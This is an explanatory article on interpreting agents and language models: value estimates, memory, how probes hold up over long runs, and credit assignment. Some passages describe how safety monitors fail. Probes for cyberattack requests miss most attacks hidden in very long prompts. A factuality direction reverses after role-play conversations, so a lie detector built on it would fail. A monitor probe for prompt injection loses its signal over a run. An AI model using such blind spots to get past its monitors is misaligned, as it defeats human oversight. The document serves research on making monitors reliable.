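An agent can choose well without a plan or a map if it can estimate how much reward each action is likely to bring. Researchers who could read these estimates would see how much reward the agent expected from an action, and might notice when a run began to go wrong. But as the work on Shapley values for value functions showed, explaining the estimates explains the agent's choices only if the agent uses them to choose.

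How hard it is to check whether an agent estimates future reward and acts on those estimates depends on the agent's design. DQN agents choose actions using their value estimates. Agents trained with A2C or PPO, and chess networks such as Leela's, have a separate value output that the policy may not depend on. Other agents have only a policy output and may or may not compute something like value to choose an action. Language models usually have no value output either, and most of their training is text prediction, without reward.

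### What goes into AlphaZero's value estimate

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess with a network that has policy and value outputs, combined with a search much like Leela's. It learned entirely by playing against itself, so its training didn't use human ideas about chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether such ideas appear in the network anyway. They defined a concept as any function of the position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or the score that Stockfish 8 gives for king safety. They then trained linear probes for these concepts on positions from human games, at every block of the network and at many points in training. After 64,000 of a million training steps, a probe could account for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from the tenth block onward.

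To find out how the value output relates to these concepts, they predicted it from a list of concept scores c:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and the weights w measure how much each concept contributes to it. When the only inputs were the differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material became important first, after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000 steps.

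These weights express the value estimate in human terms, but they don't show that the network computes it from these concepts. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation and may detect something that merely accompanies a concept. Interventions are difficult because changing one chess concept usually changes several others. The probes' mistakes suggest that the network's assessment of a position includes possible queen captures, which Stockfish leaves to its search. In all 12 of the most extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Human concepts may also miss part of what the network has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero without human labels, and reports that the program puts less emphasis on material than people do.

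AlphaZero's search uses these value estimates to choose moves. Without the search, the policy output alone determines the move, and it may not reflect the estimates. For example, Leela's policy selected other moves instead of ones that led to positions its value output rated as won.

### Why a policy might encode value

There is a mathematical reason to expect value information even in a network with only a policy output. In entropy-regularised learning, the agent earns its ordinary reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / τ). If we define the value of a state as

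V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

with the sum over all actions, it follows that

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Suppose the corridor robot's Q-values in cell 3 are 0.9 for "right" and 0.729 for "left", and τ is 0.1. The formula gives V = 0.917 and probabilities of 85% and 15%. Someone who knows τ can work backwards from these probabilities to the difference of 0.171 between the Q-values, but not to the Q-values themselves, because adding 5 to both would raise V by 5 and leave the probabilities unchanged. The policy's output therefore shows how much better one action is than another, but not how good the agent's situation is. The network might compute V while producing the probabilities, but the formula doesn't require it to.

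The formula also holds only if the policy is optimal for this objective. A robot that has learned to output "right" with near certainty everywhere gives the same action probabilities in cells with very different values. In a language model trained only to predict text, a continuation may be likely only because people often write it.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, apply a relative of this formula to language model agents. When developers train a language model by reward, they usually limit how far it can move from a reference version of itself. For an optimal policy with a penalty of strength β on such movement,

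Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

The left side is the advantage of an action. If training raised the probability of a tool call from 20% to 40%, the logarithm is 0.69, so the call has a positive advantage. The two models' probabilities aren't enough to calculate the reward for the step, which also depends on V(s) and on the expected value of the next state. For scoring steps, the advantage may be more useful than the reward anyway, because it leaves out how promising the situation already was. Oh et al. used the advantage to choose the best of eight runs, predict failures and locate faulty steps. It generally did better than confidence measures and reward models that others had trained for such purposes.

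However, no released model is exactly optimal. Oh and colleagues note that the ratio mostly reflects general differences between the two models when the reference model is distant, and carries too little signal when it is very close. They also chose whichever method of combining token scores worked best for each task. The score is computed entirely from output probabilities, so it measures how training changed the model's choices and gives no evidence that the model computes an advantage internally.

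### Prediction errors in a language model

Researchers have found value-like signals in a language model that was learning a game from its context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The first choice leads to one of two states, without reward, and the second earns a reward. The model played 30 rounds, the first seven with random choices, and the results stayed in its context. It often learned the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning, which adjusts each Q-value by a fraction of the TD error, fitted the large model's choices better than a rule that considers only the next reward, and much better than a rule that repeats earlier choices.

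They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activity and looked for features that rose and fell with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner. The best match, in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the least correlated feature in the same block did not make the model play less like a Q-learner, but this is a weak control because a feature with such a low correlation may hardly be active.

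In another task, which had no rewards, the model read a sequence of names generated by a random walk through a network of 15 points in three clusters, and had to predict the next name. Some of its features matched the TD errors of a learner that predicts how often it will visit each point in future, much like the belief map of Yau and colleagues. The best correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a signal that measures only how surprising the next point is. Zeroing the best-matching feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. So the model seems to use TD-like signals even without rewards, perhaps as a general means of predicting what comes later in a text. Demircan and colleagues studied only one model and trained separate autoencoders for each task.

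### A few neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for estimates of value in models that answer maths questions. They treated each unfinished answer as a state, with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a state is then the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there.

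Their probe is a small two-layer network that reads the activity of one layer and outputs a forecast V. They trained it by TD learning, which means minimising the squares of these errors:

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) at each token

δ = r − V(s_T) at the end

Each forecast therefore moves towards the next one, and the last moves towards the actual result. The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, which they call "neurons" and which are single numbers in the residual stream, starting with those that had the smallest weights. With under 1% of the neurons left, the probe still predicted success about as well as with all of them, even from activity at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

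To test whether the model needs these neurons, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reward, normally gets 75.2% of the questions in MATH500 right. For comparison, they zeroed as many random neurons, neurons chosen in the same way by a probe for the next token, and neurons that Wanda, a standard method for shrinking networks, ranks as important:

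| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell little or not at all on questions that only required recalling a fact. With the value neurons in layer 2 zeroed, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one such test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward.

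Another possible explanation is that small errors add up over longer answers. A recalled fact takes a few tokens, while a maths answer may take hundreds. If the damage caused a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens, a ten-token answer would avoid one 98% of the time, and a 300-token answer only 55% of the time. The comparison also comes from layer 2, where zeroing the value neurons harmed the maths least. In layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%, the model may have lost much more than its estimate of reward.

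Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons overlap with those whose activity is unusually large. In many language models, a few positions in the residual stream hold far larger values than the rest, and removing them can disrupt the network whatever the task. Removing unusually large or influential parts of layer 2, chosen in four other ways, lowered accuracy to 65.8% at worst, so size alone probably doesn't explain the fall to 37.0% there. Xu and colleagues leave a fuller check to later work and thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication.

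They also looked for neurons that track the TD error. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish it many times from the end of each one. They took the change in success rate from one paragraph to the next as the TD error and trained another probe to predict it. A small share of neurons was again enough. In their examples, one neuron in layer 5 peaks when the model finds the key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted and measured errors had an average rank correlation of only 0.28, even after excluding all changes of 0.3 or less. The researchers call these neurons "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that many neuroscientists believe signal TD errors. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes a competing model in which the brain cells signal whether a meaningful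 event is causally related to a recent one.

### Value or difficulty?

A probe can predict success by recognising easy questions. Xu and colleagues chose TD learning partly to discourage this, but their main test compares forecasts across questions before the model has written anything. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67 and question length alone averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, length did better on both sets.

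He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, measured this problem directly. They had four models answer each question 32 times and trained probes on activity from about 15% of the way through the answers. The probes predicted success fairly well across questions, but when He and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, most of this ability disappeared:

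| Average AUROC | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

In two of the models, probes could also predict success very early in an answer, when the model would almost never have been right if forced to finish immediately. The probes must have been detecting something other than the solution.

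The same happens with agents that use tools. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores every run with its task's failure rate, ignoring what happened in the run. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Another 18 pairs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half right, and the remaining pair is ranked wrongly. The AUROC is 0.90, though the predictor can't tell any two runs of the same task apart.

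In the data sets they studied, over 99.93% of such pairs compare different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only the failure rates scored up to 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5 within a task. Early in a run, probes of the agent's internal activity and monitors of its actions mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task, though the signal grew stronger later. They estimate that stopping runs early saves resources only if the within-task score reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Finer labels don't necessarily solve the problem. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for each time step, with step-by-step reward labels, but a probe for step five, for example, could still score well by detecting hard tasks.

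Some evidence for a signal beyond difficulty survives these checks. Xu et al. had a model write four candidates for each next step and used the TD-error probe to pick one. All four continue the same answer to the same question, so difficulty can't explain which one the probe picks. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. He et al. trained new probes only on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, taken from the same stage of the answer. At the last stage, their within-question AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. But much of the answer is already written by then, and the probes may be detecting the model's confidence in it.

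### Training a model with its own forecast

For some purposes, a value estimate should measure difficulty. When developers train a model by reward, they usually compare the reward for an answer with a baseline, the model's average reward on that question. If the model normally succeeds 70% of the time, a right answer counts as +0.3 and a wrong one as −0.7. The baseline often comes from many attempts at each question or from a critic, a separate network about as large as the model.

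In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe to estimate the baseline from the model's activity at the end of the question and the end of the reasoning, along with its uncertainty about its tokens. Using an answer to set its own baseline would bias the training, so they have the model answer each question twice and calculate each answer's baseline from the other. On one set of maths questions, the probe predicted success rates more accurately than a separate critic did. In training on six kinds of task, the method did better than DAPO, a leading method that uses groups of attempts.

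This is good evidence that a model's activity contains a usable estimate of how likely the model is to succeed at a task. But the training program, not the model, uses the estimate, so we can't tell from this whether the model would act on it. The estimate also can't guide the choice between two actions, because it is the same for both.

### When the information doesn't reach the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested whether an agent's moves follow the values in its activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose map Arghal and colleagues had probed, in a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They assumed that the agent assigns each state a value g, a weighted sum of the activity that the state produces, and picks moves by the entropy-regularised rule with τ = 1:

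p(a | s) = exp(g(s after a)) / Σ exp(g(s after a′))

They fitted the weights to the agent's own moves. On held-out moves, the values predicted which of four directions the agent took 29.2% of the time using activity from before the written reasoning, and 45.2% using activity from after it. The same method predicted an ideal planner's moves substantially better. The activity therefore contains information about which states are worth reaching, but the agent's moves do not reliably reflect it.

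To measure the mismatch, Okcu and colleagues calculated how much value the agent lost by not making the best move for the state their probes decoded, accounting for uncertainty about that state. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. But the values used in this calculation predicted fewer than half of the agent's moves, so they are a rough guide to its preferences, and part of the loss may come from their poor fit. Okcu and colleagues also transplanted written reasoning from one decision into another, and the agent's move followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the activations gave them only limited control over the move.

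### Separating value, confidence and difficulty

Maths questions are a poor place to tell these three apart. Before the model starts writing, the value of its situation is its average success rate on the question, which is also a measure of the question's difficulty for that model. Once it has finished, the value is the probability that the answer is right, which is what confidence should be. A better experiment would change the three quantities separately, for example with an agent that attempts one programming task many times and earns a stated number of points for finishing it:

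| What the signal tracks | Prize rises from 1 to 10 points | The run takes a bad turn |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Rises tenfold | Falls |
| Confidence of success | Stays the same | Falls |
| Difficulty of the task | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Researchers could measure the true value at any point by letting the agent finish many times from there. They would also need runs whose instructions mention a 10-point prize the agent can't win, because a probe might detect the number in the prompt rather than an estimate of future reward.

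Showing that an agent uses the value signal to choose actions requires an intervention. V(s) is the same for every action available in the present state, so it doesn't favour one over another, but it should affect whether the agent carries on. Suppose finishing earns 10 points and giving up earns 4. An agent that maximises its expected points should continue as long as its chance of finishing is above 40%. Researchers could steer the value signal up or down without changing the text and see whether the agent gives up later or earlier. To test a choice between two actions, they would need to raise the estimated value of one action's outcome and count how often the agent switches to that action. Random edits of the same size should have little effect, and the agent should remain as good at the task as before. Zeroing the value neurons fails this last condition because the model can no longer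 do the maths, so its behaviour afterwards doesn't show how it normally chooses.

The same test would show whether a signal only forecasts success or also helps cause it. If it only forecasts success, raising it should make the agent persist for longer without improving its chances. When He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions found by comparing answers to the same question, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.3% to 84.6%. Those directions must therefore affect the reasoning itself, not just a forecast of its outcome.

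## Where an agent keeps its memory, and whether its internal signals keep their meaning

To follow a value signal through a long run, researchers need it to mean the same thing at step 500 as at step 5. Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all assume that a direction in a network's activity represents one thing wherever it appears. This assumption is fairly safe for a classifier, whose inputs are independent, but an agent's state accumulates. By step 500 its activity reflects everything that has happened so far, and may be quite unlike its activity on the short prompts researchers used to train their probe.

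### Where memory can sit

Some agents, such as the Sokoban agent with its channels for long-term plans, use a recurrent network, which keeps its memory in a vector. A researcher can copy the whole vector, train probes on it or replace it with another, but has to work out what the numbers mean.

A language model agent's context is easier to work with, because anyone can read it, change "The lamp is green" to "The lamp is red" and rerun the agent. But deleting the line may not remove the information, because the agent might infer it from the record of its later moves.

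The model also keeps a second version of that text. As *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains, each layer stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. The key affects how much attention a token receives, and the value is the information it passes on. Researchers can edit this cache without changing the text. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an edit to one layer just before the answer changed what the model wrote afterwards. Swapping cached values between runs with and without the edit reproduced about 54% of this effect, and swapping keys reproduced about 14%. But *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that overwriting a single field in the cache fails. One likely reason is that later tokens have already drawn on the old entry, so their keys and values still reflect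 it.

Many agents also write notes or files and look them up later. These are as easy to read as the context, but a stored note may have no effect on what the agent does. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests each stored memory by comparing the model's behaviour without it, with it and with an altered version.

An agent can also keep its memory in the environment. A robot that leaves a door open behind it needs no internal record of having searched that room. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives evidence that reinforcement learning agents can use their surroundings as memory in this way, even if nobody designed them to. A probe of the robot's network would not find this memory, so a researcher would have to close the door and see whether the robot searches the room again.

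### A map in the memory of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to find their way through simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch, and received only their own position and heading relative to the start, and the goal's position, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Nothing in the design favoured building a map.

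In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by feeling their way along walls. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where a failed run counts as zero and a successful one as the shortest path's length divided by the length of the agent's path. To measure how much of its past an agent used, the researchers rebuilt its memory from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, which corresponds to 89 metres of travel on average.

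After an agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design, which began at the original start with the same goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. It cut out the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had not visited. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start. With an empty memory, or one that an untrained network had built up along the same path, its efficiency was about 13 points lower. So about 13 of the 22 points gained come from what the first agent had learned to store, and the rest must have another cause.

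A separate decoder network could also draw a floor plan from the final memory. The area it marked as free overlapped with the real free area by 32.5% (the shared area divided by the area that either covers), compared with 12.5% for the untrained network's memory. The map is rough, and part of it must come from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. The agent's memory was also selective. Wijmans and colleagues decoded the agent's earlier positions less accurately when those positions were on detours that had led nowhere. They found no conclusive evidence of a map in the memory of agents with a depth camera, which may not need one.

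The second agent had trained to use transplanted memories, so its success shows what the memory contains rather than how the first agent uses it. Neither agent had trained in the test houses, so the result also shows that the memory's code is similar across houses. But every transplanted memory came from the end of a run, so the experiment doesn't test whether the code stays the same during a run.

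### Conversations that reverse a factuality signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for language models. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They assembled yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. They gave the model each question with each answer, and recorded its activity while it processed the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression on 90% of the questions found the direction that best separates true answers from false ones. If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, then

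margin = Σ [ φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer) ]

with the sum over all questions in a set. A negative margin means that false answers now score higher than true ones.

Before the held-out questions, the researchers added a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. The factuality direction's margin on those questions shrank and then turned negative. An ethics direction found in the same way also reversed. These directions may have tracked the answer the conversation called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a factuality direction that such instructions don't reverse.

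They then replayed two ready-made conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it turned negative. Gemma's own answers changed too. These are the shares it got right:

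| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers count denying qualia, or subjective experience, as the factual answer. That is open to dispute, more so than the answers about chakras.

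The margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers gave Gemma only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it generate its own replies. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on such themes had much less effect. Adding one exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier answers moved the margin for chakras partway back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's activity adapts to the role it is playing, and that its underlying knowledge need not have changed.

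The reversal appeared in every layer where factuality could be read reliably, from about a third of the way through the network onwards, so choosing another layer would not have helped. It did help in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), where probes trained on simple statements got negated ones backwards in early layers but not in middle ones. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion one hardly any. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but the researchers couldn't test it on the longer conversations because it answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with. They tried only a few conversations and don't know what mechanism causes the change.

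The direction may not have changed its meaning, since after both conversations it still separated true from false on general questions. It may always have represented something like "the answer that fits the present role", which in a short prompt is the same as the true answer. Either way, a lie detector built on it would fail late in the chakra conversation, where it would pass false claims and flag true ones.

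The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues used Gemma's activity just before an answer to find a direction that predicts "yes". Adding this direction with no prior conversation made Gemma more likely to say yes. Adding it after the consciousness conversation had the same effect, but adding it after the chakra conversation made Gemma more likely to say no. A steering direction that works in one long context may therefore not work in another.

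### Probes trained on short prompts

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that detects whether a model has enough information to do its task, which a developer might want to use on an agent. They trained it on single questions and applied it unchanged to conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per turn. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, its AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55, so at worst it ranked most turns backwards. It typically signalled one or two turns too early that the model had enough information.

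Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, and their direction was 57 to 81 degrees away from every direction the single-question probes had used, so the information was present but encoded differently. However, the 0.93 overstates how well these probes work, because a conversation usually becomes answerable near its end, and position relative to the end alone scored 0.934. Among turns with the same turn number, the new probes averaged about 0.80, and a classifier that saw only the user's words did as well.

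A probe can also fail on long inputs when its signal hasn't changed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in very long prompts full of computer code, some approaching a million tokens:

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
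|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

If 50 of 900,000 tokens belong to the harmful request, an average gives them a combined weight of 0.006%, which is too little for a probe to detect. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it also missed most attacks. The third probe computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, so the rest of the prompt no longer dilutes the request. This gives harmless text more chances to set off a false alarm, and one variant that picks out single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the cost. A monitor that reads an agent's whole run has the same difficulty,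 since one bad step may take up very little of the transcript.

### Sparse autoencoders and slow features

Sparse autoencoders have a problem with time built into their training. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the standard objective adds up its penalty token by token. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that the features h at different tokens are independent:

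P(h₁, h₂, …, h_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖h₁‖₁) · exp(−λ‖h₂‖₁) · … · exp(−λ‖h_T‖₁)

A standard autoencoder assumes that the activity at each token in a text is independent and identically distributed, as classifier testing assumes of its examples. Language models clearly violate this assumption. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in the activity at a token. The activity also grew more complex as a text went on, but a standard autoencoder allows for the same number of features throughout. It tends to capture new information at each token and miss information that persists, such as the topic or who is speaking.

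The proposed remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits a model's activity into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slowly changing half of the model's activity, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard autoencoders. The method reconstructed the activity about as accurately as the autoencoders did. Because a method built to predict from context should score well on slowness, an editing experiment is better evidence. A model read a random walk through a small network of words, and the researchers edited its activity to replace the walk's current position with another. Edits using the predictable part shifted the model's next predictions correctly for four of nine positions, while edits using standard autoencoders did so for none.

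In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep the usual design but train 20% of the features to be similar on neighbouring tokens and different across texts. Probes on these autoencoders were much better than probes on standard ones at identifying which subject an exam question was about, and almost as good at grammar.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that this decides beforehand which features should be slow. They let each feature learn its own persistence ρ:

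sₜ = ρsₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)aₜ

The feature's response to the present token is a, and its running state is s. The autoencoder rebuilds the activity from s. With ρ = 0.5, the state decays by half after one token, and with ρ = 0.99 this takes 69 tokens. Most features decayed fast, and a few decayed very slowly.

Luo and colleagues tried this on recorded runs of a language model agent that had encountered a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. They replayed the runs through a small monitor model, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text and applied it unchanged at positions up to 350 tokens later. Standard and fast features detected the injection best at first, then fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. A running state retains an old signal by design, even if the monitor's own activity no longer contains it. Luo and colleagues think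 both this carried-over state and fresh activity contribute to the clearer signal. Steering along the slow features also changed the monitor's verdict, but nobody has tested whether these features affect the agent that produced the runs.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) address very long transcripts by training an autoencoder on the average activity over each turn, which gives 128 features per turn regardless of its length. Its reconstruction error on these averages was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for a standard autoencoder. In one hand-picked example, a model had answered a number puzzle wrongly. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the standard ones covered only digits and arithmetic. An average can't show when in a turn something happened, so the method is better suited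 to a first reading of a long run than to finding a faulty step.

### Testing a signal over a whole run

Suppose researchers have a probe for whether a software agent's server is running, trained on the first few steps of many runs. At steps 5, 50 and 500 of new runs, they could make two versions that differ only in a tool result reporting the server up or down. Both versions would have the same length and position, so neither could give away the answer. The researchers would vary the wording and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. They would apply the original probe with its original threshold, alongside one retrained at each point:

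| Original probe at step 500 | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The signal can still be read in the same way |
| Wrong or reversed | Right | The information is present, but the network encodes it differently |
| Wrong | Wrong | This layer has lost the information, or holds it in a form the probe can't read |

They would also steer along the original direction at each point. If a push towards "down" makes the agent restart a running server at step 5, the same push should do so at step 500, and pushes of the same size in random directions should not.

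Researchers have to decide before the test what the signal should track. If a misleading message convinces the agent that a running server is down, a signal that tracks what the agent takes to be true should switch, but one that tracks what is true should not. The test also has to include facts the run is about. If tested only on general facts, the factuality probe would have passed after both the conversation about consciousness and the one about chakras.

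## Can an outcome be traced to one step? Credit over time

When a classifier gives a wrong label, researchers have one input and one forward pass to examine. If a software agent fails after 500 steps, they have 500 possible causes to consider. The error message may appear at the last step even though the agent made the mistake at the twelfth. Several mistakes may each have been enough to cause the failure, and the agent may have corrected others. Training algorithms face the same problem of credit assignment, but they can average over many runs, while someone explaining a particular failure has only one.

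### What counts as the decisive step

Most research on failed language model agents looks for the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which is to keep everything before the step, replace the action with a correct one, and let the agent continue. If the new run succeeds, the step was decisive.

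The corridor robot shows how much this depends on circumstances. The robot starts in cell 1, with the charger in cell 5. It first drives left into the wall, which wastes a move. It then goes right to cell 3, turns back to cell 2, and finally goes right all the way to the charger. The trip takes seven moves instead of four, because the bump cost one move and the turn cost two. Whether these mistakes matter depends on how many moves the battery allows. The table assumes that correcting one mistake leaves the other in place:

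| Moves in the battery | Correct only the bump | Correct only the turn | Decisive step | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Arrives | Arrives | None needed | None |
| 6 | Arrives | Arrives | Bump | Turn |
| 5 | Fails | Arrives | Turn | Turn |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | None | Bump |

With seven moves, the robot recovers from both mistakes. With six, it fails only because it made both, and the bump is blamed because it came first, although the turn wasted more moves. With four, either mistake is enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one doesn't help and there is no decisive step. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for such cases by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would rescue the run. Here, that set contains both mistakes.

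The last column follows *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which defines the decisive step as the one where the failure becomes unrecoverable. The two definitions pick the same step only when the battery allows five moves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the origin of a failure, the earliest step with a deviation that led to it, and notes that this may not be the decisive step.

Language model agents choose their words partly at random, so after a correction the agent may repeat a later mistake in some reruns and avoid it in others. A correction therefore changes the probability of success. If any helpful replacement counted as a correction, a very good first step, such as writing a list of pitfalls to avoid, could make step 1 decisive in almost every failed run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts only steps that were themselves mistaken. The cause may also be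 something the agent never did, such as checking a file, in which case there is no step to identify. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for missing actions, and another for errors from which the agent recovered.

### Scoring every step by the final reward

An early method for game-playing agents scores all the steps instead of looking for one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, collect many episodes from an agent and train a separate model to predict the final reward y from the states and actions:

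y ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

Here f is a learned summary of each step, and the weight w is that step's importance. The summaries come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that shares information across similar steps and similar episodes. The method needs no access to the agent's network.

To test the weights, the researchers took the longest unbroken stretch among the top-ranked steps. They replayed the episode up to that stretch, substituted random actions during it, and let the agent finish. If l is the stretch's share of the episode and d is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change, then

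score = log l − log d

A low score means a short stretch had a large effect. EDGE scored best in all three games tested, including against RUDDER, an earlier method that also learns to predict the final reward and divides it among the steps. The researchers then forced random actions at 30 steps that EDGE had identified as important across many episodes. In Pong, this reduced the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by other methods. In two games with simulated robots, EDGE beat the next-best method by only one to two points.

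This test measures how fragile the result is at each step, not whether the agent made a mistake there. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the agent was out of position, but it must have got out of position earlier, so the highlighted steps are where the loss became visible. EDGE's main weights are also the same for every episode, so they describe how much a given step, such as step 40, usually matters. To explain a particular episode, EDGE adds steps that closely resemble the generally important ones.

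### Feature attribution and run logs

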